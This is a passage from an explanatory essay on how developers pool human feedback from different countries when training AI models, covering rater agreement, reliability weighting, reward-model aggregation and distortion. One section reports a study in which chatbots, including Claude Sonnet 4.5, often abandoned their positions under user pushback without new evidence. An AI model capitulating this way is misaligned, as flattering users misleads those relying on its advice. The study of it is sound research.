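Most of these studies recruited people online, and many required good English. This probably makes countries look more alike than they are, since people who read English well and take part in online research may have more in common with Americans than their compatriots do. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is disproportionately White, Western and educated. Davani and colleagues chose countries partly based on where their panel could reach people, and did not examine divisions specific to one region, such as caste.

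How well raters understand English also affects how to interpret their answers. In D3CODE, raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Raters elsewhere are unlikely to have understood English better, but they may have been less willing to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings are guesses.

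Small samples have the opposite effect and can create differences by chance. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study of personalised models, says PRISM's British and American samples had 300 people each. That leaves about 900 people for 33 other national studies, or 27 per country on average. With 27 people, the margin of error on a yes/no question is about 19 percentage points, and the margin on the gap between two such countries is about 27 points. At that sample size, even the 26-point gap between the United States and India in Meta's survey would be hard to distinguish from chance. CoVal's 297 new participants averaged fewer than ten per country.

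English-only tasks can also show raters answers that differ from those people in their country usually receive. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models on the same everyday prompts in five languages, nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Some models shifted towards tradition and security in Hindi. Indian raters who judge only English answers may therefore be reacting to values that Hindi speakers encounter less often.

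## Raising agreement before pooling

Some of the disagreement in international feedback comes from careless work or unclear instructions, and developers can try to remove it before they pool. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter from WAC Clearinghouse, describes how content analysts do this. They have a second person code the data, calculate agreement, inspect the disagreements, refine the coding scheme, and repeat until agreement is adequate. If a variable stays unreliable, Bundy (2012) lists remedies such as redefining it, splitting it, retraining the coders, or dropping the variable or a coder. All of these can raise alpha, but redefining a variable changes the question, and the answers come from a different group once a coder is dropped.

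### A tightened rubric

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, studied what chatbots do when a user pushes back. In each of 198 conversations, the user stated a view while asking for advice, then insisted on it without offering new evidence. If the model changed its position, coders judged whether it had a good reason ("principled") or gave in ("capitulation"). This was the hardest of their three tasks. In a pilot with 30 conversations, agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.52, below the researchers' minimum of 0.7.

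The researchers then made three changes. Coders could call a change of position principled only if they could quote words from the model's answer to support this. If the reason was unclear, they had to code it as capitulation. A new code covered borderline cases between capitulation and a mixture of capitulation and principled change. Kappa rose to 0.74.

Part of this increase came from changing what the categories meant. "Principled" used to mean that the model changed its position for a good reason, but now it meant that the answer contained a reason someone could quote. "Capitulation" now included cases that nobody could classify. Two coders who were unsure about an answer would now agree, but they would know no more about why the model had changed its position. The two kappas also come from different conversations, which may explain some of the difference.

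The results depend on these rules. Coders classed 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes of position as principled and 49% as capitulation. The paper describes the first figure as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound, but classing doubtful cases as capitulation should make the first a lower bound and the second an upper bound. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the researchers finalized the new rules before or after the pilot.

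Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a quotation favours people who cite evidence, and that coders may mistake reasons based on oral tradition or personal experience for capitulation. Suppose raters in Country B consider a parent's experience a good reason to change one's mind, but raters in Country A don't. A rubric that allows only cited evidence would raise agreement between the countries by making raters in both apply A's view.

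### Applying a rule or reporting a view

Whether that is a problem depends on what the data are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a standard that someone else has written, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own view. To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

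| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. The short definition made little difference, and the people who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinion. Only the detailed guidelines produced high agreement, with a kappa of 0.78. Nothing suggests that the guidelines changed anyone's opinion of the posts, so this result shows that people can apply the standard consistently whether or not they agree with it.

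Prescriptive annotation suits a written safety rule. If a company forbids answers that state a lethal dose of a medicine, a rater in either country who overlooks the dose has made a mistake, and training can help. Low agreement then means that raters misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge the standard. But Röttger and colleagues warn that minority views may be ignored if marginalised people have no part in choosing that standard. Guidelines also can't cover every case, so raters fill the gaps with their own judgment.

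Training cannot correct a personal preference. In the job-abroad example, nine of the 20 raters preferred answer y, which gives most weight to the parents' wishes. If the developers told everyone to choose the answer that encourages independence, all 20 would probably choose x. The developers would learn that raters can recognise such an answer, but nothing about what people in A and B want. Training is still useful to teach raters to read both answers fully and use the rating tool correctly, as long as it doesn't teach them which answer to prefer.

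Many feedback tasks mix the two approaches. A rule against disrespectful answers clearly applies to an answer that contains an insult, but it is less clear whether it applies to one that tells an adult to ignore her parents' advice. Developers can split the task, first asking raters whether the answer tells her to ignore the advice and then whether they find that acceptable. A reliability threshold is useful for the first question, while the second is a survey of raters' opinions. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that the link between a label and the guidelines behind it is usually lost during annotation, and proposes recording both for each item. Developers could then see whether raters in A and B had applied different rules or understood the same rule differently.

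### Removing raters who disagree

Developers can also filter the data instead of changing the instructions. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, meaning careless or dishonest raters. One was the American part of DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, including the 19 raters previously removed for poor work. The other was a survey of 207 online workers about their jobs, 40 of whom were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with three common methods, including average agreement with the other raters, and removed those with the lowest scores.

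On DICES, two of the methods helped slightly when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of raters. On the survey, no method ever classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone. As the filters removed more people, they increasingly removed honest raters who disagreed, and the average labels moved further from those of all honest raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters.

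The filters failed because they were designed to detect erratic raters. Most spammers in these datasets were hard to distinguish from honest raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always chooses the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, perhaps more often than a careful rater with a minority view. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using test questions with known answers and recording how long raters spend on each item, neither of which penalises an unusual opinion.

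Even drastic filtering of raters may not raise agreement to a conventional threshold. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) started with 80 trained raters from different language backgrounds and occupations who had all scored the same 140 English essays. They fitted Rasch models, which allow for differences in severity, and kept only the 12 raters whose scores were neither too erratic nor too predictable on any of the 11 scales. Alpha for the overall score rose from 0.297 to 0.579, still below the lower conventional threshold.

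By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over the original 80 raters would have a reliability of about 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the remaining 12. Filtering therefore nearly doubled the agreement between individual raters but made the average slightly less reproducible. The selection makes sense for Bannò and colleagues, who wanted internally consistent reference scores. Before removing 68 of 80 raters from several countries, a developer would have to check where those 68 came from.

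Dropping disputed items raises agreement without removing any raters. In the two-country dataset, dropping the 20 contested answers would raise alpha from 0.80 to 1 and hide the disagreement between the countries.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

A less drastic method keeps everyone but gives some raters more influence than others. Most methods of this kind build on an algorithm that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together:

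1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. For each rater, calculate how often they gave each label when the true label was x, and how often when it was y. This table is the rater's confusion matrix. Also calculate how common each true label is.
3. For each item, calculate the probability of each possible true label from these tables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities, until the results stop changing.

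The calculation in step 3 is

P(true label t | observed labels) ∝ π_t × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

Here π_t is the overall frequency of label t, and C₁(t, y₁) is the probability that rater 1 gives label y₁ when the true label is t. Dividing by the total over all possible labels makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, though the algorithm may settle on a solution that is not the best overall.

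The Dawid-Skene algorithm works well when true labels exist. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters, two of whom were adversarial. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered the correct label 87.3% of the time and Dawid-Skene 94.4%. When mediocre raters replaced the adversarial ones, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points. The advantage grew to about 9–11 points when raters made different errors on the two kinds of item, because the algorithm estimates a separate error rate for each kind.

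### Reliability weighting for language models

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) applies the same idea to preference data in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO runs Dawid-Skene with three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), drops comparisons whose most probable label is a tie, and uses the most probable winner of each remaining comparison as the training label. A rater's reliability score is their probability of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible true labels.

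RGPO then measures how far the raters who chose a side agree, counting each in proportion to their reliability. If p is the weighted share of votes for one answer, consistency is

s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The comparison's weight in training is ½(tanh(s) + 1), so comparisons count more when reliable raters agree on them.

The researchers tried RGPO on about 10,500 comparisons from 227 raters and on 11,800 from HelpSteer2. When they trained a Llama model with DPO on the first dataset, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, was 43.7% without RGPO and 46.6% with it. For a Qwen model, the rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the paper's other results are better with RGPO, some by a wide margin. Removing the Dawid-Skene step eliminated the Llama model's gain on Arena-Hard. Win rates on general benchmarks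 don't measure whether the trained model suits one group of raters better than another.

In both datasets, 12% of comparisons counted as ties under unweighted aggregation. Under RGPO, the share rose to 29% in the first dataset and 32% in HelpSteer2, so RGPO drops many disputed items as well as weighting raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone who supplied the first rating of an item as one rater, everyone who supplied the second as another, and so on. The reliability score for each of these raters may therefore describe several people.

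### How a consistent minority becomes unreliable

Suppose five raters, three from country A and two from country B, judge 100 comparisons. The countries have the same preference on 80 and opposite preferences on 20. Each rater mistakenly goes against their country's preference 5% of the time, so all five are equally careful.

Dawid-Skene starts from majority votes, which usually follow A on the 20 contested comparisons because A has more raters. The algorithm therefore counts most of B's votes on them as errors. Its estimates settle at an accuracy of about 95% for each rater from A and 78% for each rater from B. When all three raters from A choose x and both from B choose y, and both labels are equally common overall, the probabilities are in the ratio

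0.95³ × 0.22² : 0.05³ × 0.78²

or about 546 to 1. A 3–2 vote has become a 99.8% probability that x is the true preference. If three of the five raters had come from B, the algorithm would have been equally sure of y.

RGPO's second stage reduces the influence of this comparison, but not by much. With reliability scores of 0.95 and 0.78, and ignoring ties, A's three raters have 65% of the weighted vote, so consistency is only 0.06. But no training weight can fall below 0.5, so the comparison gets 0.53, against 0.88 for a unanimous one. Training still moves the model towards A's choice, with 60% of the weight of a unanimous comparison.

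The effect is stronger if the dataset contains only contested questions. Raters from B would then appear to be right just 5% of the time. A rater who is almost always wrong is as informative as one who is almost always right, so the algorithm would treat B's votes for y as strong evidence for x.

The RGPO paper anticipates part of this objection. It says the true preference is a statistical device for combining conflicting judgments and is not meant to force a single objectively correct answer. But the calculation still counts every departure from the estimated preference as an error, whatever the reason for it. The paper also argues that equal weights give unreliable raters too much influence, which is a sound argument for questions with a correct answer.

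In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found the same problem in a larger simulation. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene, majority voting and three related methods recovered the minority's true labels less often but stayed accurate for the majority.

### Safeguards for reliability weighting

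One safeguard is to estimate reliability only from anchor items with a known answer. In the five-rater example, everyone would then score about 95%. But with these scores, the Dawid-Skene formula would still turn a 3–2 vote into a 95% probability for x, because it assumes that one preference is true. The fairer scores would keep the two outvoted raters from looking unreliable, but would do less to protect their votes.

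Ivey and colleagues' model, NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group instead of assuming one label for everyone, and it scores raters by how well they match their own group. In the simulation, it recovered most of the minority's labels, and its estimates of raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method. NUTMEG needs enough raters from each group. When a group made up 30% of the raters, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for that group, but a group that made up 10% needed more than 15.

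On real politeness ratings, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments better than models trained on ordinary combined labels. The difference was not significant for offensiveness ratings, where Ivey and colleagues suggest the groups did not differ systematically. NUTMEG also assumes a single true label within each group. In D3CODE, where agreement within regions was only 0.09 to 0.14, it would treat much personal disagreement as error.

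Reliability scores can also include a rater's agreement with their own earlier judgments, as in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024). A rater from B who judges consistently would get credit for it. But the rest of the score measures agreement with other raters, and one version gives more weight to raters who already score well, so a minority could still lose influence.

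Whichever method they use, developers can compare each country's average reliability score before training. If B's raters score lower but do as well as A's on questions with known answers, their low scores probably reflect different preferences. Developers should also check how many items each rater judged. In the RGPO study, the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons. Raters from a country where recruitment is difficult could easily have labelled few as well.

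### Discussion among raters

Sources disagree about whether raters should talk to one another. *Reliability in unobtrusive research*, a textbook section, recommends having coders work together as one way to overcome poor reproducibility. Krippendorff requires them to work independently, without communicating about the task. Bundy advises coders to seek consensus while they build the scheme and train, but not during the final coding.

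Krippendorff's rule suits measuring the reliability of individual judgments. To measure the reliability of group decisions, developers need several groups to discuss the same items separately. Vishwarupe and colleagues calculated kappa from the coders' separate judgments and resolved disagreements about the hardest category only for the final data.

Discussion can still improve the judgments themselves. A rater who preferred the Sieve of Eratosthenes as an answer to a question about group theory would probably change their mind once someone explained the mistake. Raters who disagree about when Malaysia became independent might discover that they mean different events. In both cases, they agree because they know more. On the question about the job abroad, raters might also hear a consideration they had missed, but a lone rater from B in a group from A might stop arguing without being persuaded.

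Developers can test whether agreement comes from shared information or conformity by asking each rater for a private judgment before and after the discussion, with some groups drawn mostly from A and others mostly from B. If both kinds of group move towards the same answer, shared information is a plausible explanation. If each group moves towards its initial majority view, conformity is more likely, though a larger camp also has more arguments to offer. Asking the raters again in private a few weeks later would show whether they still hold the new view.

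## What a pooled signal learns when populations disagree

Clearer instructions, filtering and discussion remove some disagreement, but people in different countries may still prefer different answers. If developers pool these judgments, the reward model has to give each answer one score for everyone. Those scores depend on how firmly each group holds its view and on which answers the raters compared.

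### Two pooled examples

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer answer x and the other 40% always prefer y. A reward model trained on all their judgments learns that x wins 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, x's reward is then higher than y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, which describes the split accurately.

Reinforcement learning turns this modest lead into near-certainty. With the usual penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, the best the language model can do is give each answer with a probability proportional to

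π₀(answer) × e^(r(answer) / λ)

Here π₀ is the probability that the model gave the answer before this stage of training, r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model started out giving x and y equally often and λ is 0.1, x becomes e^4.05, or about 58, times as likely as y, so the trained model gives x about 98% of the time. With a λ of 1, it would give x 60% of the time. The strength of the penalty therefore also determines how often the 40% who prefer y get it.

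If the model can't tell which group a user belongs to, always giving x suits 60% of people, while giving x and y in a 60–40 mix suits only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²), so giving x almost every time is not necessarily a mistake. But always giving x fails the same 40% of people every time.

In the second example, the larger group loses. Suppose 60% of raters belong to group A and choose x with probability 0.55, while the 40% in group B choose x with probability 0.05. Pooled support for x is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35. Answer y now leads by 0.62, and the same training produces a model that gives y 99.8% of the time, although group A leans towards x.

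Whether this result is reasonable depends on why A's figure is 0.55. If everyone in A is nearly indifferent, choosing y over x is a small loss for A and matters a lot to B. If 55% of A firmly prefer x and 45% firmly prefer y, then y is the choice of 65% of all raters. But the figure would also be 0.55 if everyone in A firmly preferred x and nine in ten of their judgments were random clicks (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1). In that case, 60% of people prefer x, but y wins because raters in A were careless. The pooled data look the same in all three cases. Asking raters in A to judge the pair again would help distinguish them.

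### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which other answers the raters saw. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

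The proof rests on a property of the best fit. For each answer x, the wins that the model predicts must add up to the wins that the raters produced:

Σ σ(r(x) − r(c)) = Σ P(x preferred to c), summed over every other answer c

If the model predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward also means more predicted wins against every other answer, so the answer with the most wins overall must have the highest reward.

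Suppose there is a third answer, z. The 60% who prefer x to y rank the answers x, y, z, and the 40% who prefer y to x rank them y, z, x.

| Answer | Preferred to x | Preferred to y | Preferred to z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The reward model now scores y about 0.31 higher than x. With a λ of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model gives y about 95% of the time. No one's preference between x and y has changed, and no one ranks z first. Adding z reversed the result because y beats z more reliably than x does.

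Voting theorists call x a Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select such an option because it favours consensus and smooths over sharp disagreement. The paper suggests that this may be one reason some models' answers feel like a "safe average". Choosing y in the example is easy to defend, since everyone ranks it first or second while 40% rank x last, but it is harder to justify letting the outcome depend on whether z was among the answers.

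This dependence also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If more than a third of the raters who favour x falsely claimed that z is better than y, y's count would fall below 0.60 and x would win. One rule that removes this incentive is random dictatorship, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). It draws one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. In the first example, it would give x 60% of the time and suit only 52% of people on average.

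The Borda result assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often. InstructGPT nearly met the last condition within each prompt, because the researchers used every pair from each ranking. Developers who collect one comparison per prompt don't meet it, so the reward model has to infer the missing comparisons from other prompts.

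### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled feedback ranks answers by average utility, meaning the average benefit to people, if raters' departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and have the same distribution for every answer. Random error often meets these conditions, but national differences usually don't, because they make opinions vary widely on some questions, such as those about family duties, and hardly at all on others, such as arithmetic.

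They illustrate the failure with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, and 20% gain 20 from it, the average benefit of including it is 3.2. But four out of five raters vote against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out. If raters always choose the answer that is better for them, their comparisons don't show how much better it is.

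Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons of this kind, no matter how much data it has. They give an example in which the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, yet the learned ranking differs from the ranking by average utility. But they caution against giving more weight to strong preferences, because a model that caters to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

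### Detecting hidden differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to find out whether something missing from the data, such as the raters' country, affects their judgments. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers x to y is

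Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large s. For the whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the variance of the means divided by the total variance. A low r² suggests that much of the variation comes from something the model can't see.

They tried this on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. With the version above, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, even though the training data did not indicate that it mixed two standards. A second version gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41). Because an r² of 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other, developers should compare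 values from the same version.

A developer could apply the same test to countries by training on country A's data, on country B's data and on both. But the researchers tested mixed instructions, and differences between national populations may be much smaller. A low r² can also result from careless rating, which the method treats as another hidden influence. The method also needs many overlapping comparisons, because a 60–40 split on a single pair could come from either a small difference in means with a small spread or a large difference with a large spread.

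The spread can also guide training. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range instead reduced this to 20% with the first version and 13% with the second, but lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness by about two percentage points. Applied to countries, this approach would favour answers that no population strongly rejects. It would do little for the question about the job abroad, because both answers have firm opponents.

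### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility pooling can lose, using a ratio from voting theory. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

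Their analysis assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing x over y with a probability of σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter β, which all users share, sets how closely choices follow utilities. The analysis considers one prompt at a time and, for the main results, unlimited comparisons. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

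(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible β by assuming that people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. This gives a β of 4.60 and a minimum distortion of about 2.34.

The limit arises because, in pooled comparisons, a few people with a lot at stake can look exactly like many people with little at stake. Suppose 19% of users assign a utility of 1 to answer *a* and 0 to every other answer, while the remaining 81% assign 0 to *a* and 0.1 to every other answer. At a β of 4.60, the two groups' preferences cancel out, so every comparison splits 50–50, even though *a* has an average utility of 0.19 and the others only 0.08. The developer therefore can't use the pooled comparisons to distinguish *a* from the rest, and if there are many answers, will almost never find it by guessing.

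Ordinary RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the earlier model has a distortion above this minimum but no higher than the minimum squared, or about 5.5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum exactly. Instead of using a single score, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the three-answer example, it would choose x, which wins 60% of comparisons with each of the other two answers.

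With a limit on drift, RLHF can do far worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β. In an example that Gölz and colleagues construct, raters mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, so the reward model learns how a and b do against c but very little about which of them people prefer. The language model almost never gives c, and the drift limit keeps it from starting to. It therefore chooses between a and b, and it picks the one with much lower average utility. Developers risk a mild form of this when they train on comparisons of answers from other models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the model that developers then train.

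These are worst cases, so the figure of 2.34 doesn't predict the distortion in any real dataset. The limit applies to anonymous data. If developers had many comparisons from each user, they could estimate each user's utilities and in principle lose nothing, which is a reason to record who made each judgment. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is not enough for a varied population. Even Nash learning's guarantee covers only the population as a whole, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups. Everyone in B could be badly off while the average stays within the limit.

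### Studies of labels and reward models

There is little direct evidence on what reward models learn from divided populations, and several relevant studies examine only one stage of training. In Chua and colleagues' June 2026 study of 20 Malaysian participants, 79% of 107 prompts had more than one majority-supported answer. The researchers did not train a reward model, so the study can't show that one would have lost the additional answers. A reward model could give two acceptable answers almost equal scores, but a small lead would be enough for reinforcement learning to drop the lower-scoring one, as in the 60–40 example.

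With only three raters per prompt, ties are also common. In 44 of the 107 prompts, no single answer had the most acceptances. Chua and colleagues report that answers in position A won 57 prompts and those in position B only 36, even though B's answers received slightly more acceptances overall (220 against 212). They interpret this as a distortion caused by picking one winner, but the tie-breaking rule may be just as responsible. By a stricter count, 21% of prompts had at least two answers that all three raters accepted, compared with about 18% expected if acceptances were independent and occurred at the overall rate.

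In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo trained hate speech classifiers on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained BERT, an early language model, on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of 106 raters, averaging those outputs to get a prediction.

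| Training | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

The last column covers mistakes on posts that some raters labeled hate speech and others labeled offensive. A model trained on majority labels was on average 71% sure of its wrong answers. This is expected because a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produce the same label. The same would happen to a reward model trained on majority labels. In the 60–40 example, x would win every training comparison, and its lead would keep growing as long as training continued.

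Neither alternative made the classifier more accurate on disputed posts, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how they collect labels. But accuracy counts only one label per post as correct, so a model that learned a 2–1 split exactly would not score higher for doing so. The lower confidence is more relevant, although averaging 106 outputs lowers confidence whenever they differ, whether or not the differences are meaningful.

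Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all the disagreement. Raters had also marked the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, more than half of the words marked by either rater were marked by both. These raters apparently read the same passage but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. The dataset has no demographic information, so these differences may be personal and unrelated to country or culture.

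For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average human ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models, 56 language models and four language models acting as judges. The scores correlated substantially less with human ratings for answers that raters disagreed about, and also for answers that raters considered similarly good.

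Some of this drop would occur even if the reward models were equally good on every answer. Answers with widely spread ratings tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, so there is less variation to predict. Suppose the average ratings have a variance of 0.25 over all answers and 0.05 over the disputed ones, and a reward model's errors have a variance of 0.25 on both. Its correlation with the human averages would fall from 0.71 to 0.41. Some subsets were also tiny, since the most disputed 2% of the 750 answers is only 15. But the drop also appeared in much larger subsets of the pairs and with other ways of choosing the subsets, so it is unlikely to be chance. It remains uncertain how much of the drop comes from training on pooled judgments.

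Reward scores are still likely to be least informative where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues argue that current reward models give equally good answers different scores, so models trained on those scores overvalue one answer. This matches the first example above, in which a small difference in reward decides almost every response.

### The case for one signal

The best argument in principle for a single signal is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify training on one average-utility reward. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose consistently between uncertain prospects, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Developers would then need only one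 reward function, the average, however much people disagree.

The theorem supports average utility as a goal, but an ordinary pooled reward model doesn't reliably learn average utility, as the Pell Grant example shows. The theorem also doesn't require giving everyone the same answer. If a model can tell that one user would benefit more from x and another from y, giving each the better answer produces higher average utility than giving both the same one.

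A more practical argument is that a product shared by millions of people needs common behaviour. Users and regulators want to know what the model will do, and testers can check one set of behaviours more thoroughly than 50. A single answer is also often the best a model can do without information about the user. In the job-abroad example, giving everyone x suits 55% of people if the countries are equally large. Giving x in A and y in B suits 75%, but this advantage disappears if the model gets the user's country wrong 40% of the time.

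Having a model behave the same way for every population does little harm where populations hardly differ, as seems to be the case for everyday requests. Developers can also get common behaviour without pooling votes, by writing a rule, such as helping the user weigh her own wishes against her parents', and applying it everywhere. The rule may then lead to different advice for different users, depending on what they say about their situation.

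Developers also pool because data are scarce. Suppose 10% of the judgments on a question come from country B, and opinion within each country is fairly evenly divided. An estimate from B's judgments alone is unbiased but noisy, while the pooled estimate is less noisy but biased towards A's view. Pooling estimates B's view more accurately only if the gap between the countries is small enough.

| Judgments from B | Judgments in total | Pooling is more accurate if the gap is below |
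|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 17 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 points |

With ten judgments from country B, pooling is more accurate unless the countries differ a lot, but with 1,000, B's own data are more accurate even when the countries differ only slightly. In Meta's survey, the rates at which people in Italy and France chose the default answer differed by only two points, so a developer with 100 French judgments would benefit from adding Italian ones. The gap between the United States and India was 26 points, and adding American judgments would make an estimate for India worse even if only ten Indian judgments were available.

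The scarcity argument is stronger when developers want to serve many overlapping groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* notes that K groups can create up to 2^K combinations, so ten groups could produce 1,024 separate training problems, most with very little data. Developers can avoid some of these problems by defining fewer groups, or by letting small groups borrow from the rest without fully merging them.

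Finally, a signal shared across countries can protect minorities. If each country has its own signal, its majority controls the answers there, including answers about its own minorities. Suppose 70% of raters in B and 20% in A accept jokes that demean a religious minority living in B. A signal trained only on B's judgments would reward such jokes. If the signal is pooled and each country supplies half the raters, the acceptance rate is 45%, and the model learns to avoid them.

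That protection depends on who is in the pool. If B supplied three quarters of the raters, acceptance would rise to 57.5%, and the pooled signal would favor the jokes in both countries. Pooling protects a minority when its members hold firm views and most other people are nearly indifferent, as in the second example, or when outsiders take its side. It does not protect the 40% in the first example or the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. Developers who want to protect people from demeaning jokes can write a rule against them and have raters everywhere apply it, so the protection no longer depends on how many raters they recruit in each country.

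## Recording and reporting disagreement

A developer who trains a single model for all countries can still keep the judgments behind its training signal and publish how much the raters disagreed. Perspectivist researchers go further and want models to learn from the disagreement.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, a 2015 article on crowd judgments, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked the assumption that every item has one correct label and that raters who depart from it are making errors. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites the article among the works that led many researchers to conclude that datasets should preserve disagreements instead of reconciling them. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a paper on an earlier competition, calls training on combined labels "obviously inappropriate" for subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language.

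On this view, disagreement is information about both the item and the raters. In one example from Leonardelli and colleagues, four people scored how close two questions were in meaning, from −5 to 5. One question asks whether you have seen an alien craft and the other whether you have ever seen an alien. The scores were −1, −3, 5 and 4. Their mean, 1.25, indicates a weak match, which none of the four reported. The split shows that the wording can be read in two ways. It may also reflect one rater's habit, since a team that worked with these data noticed that the rater who gave the 5 generally favoured positive scores.

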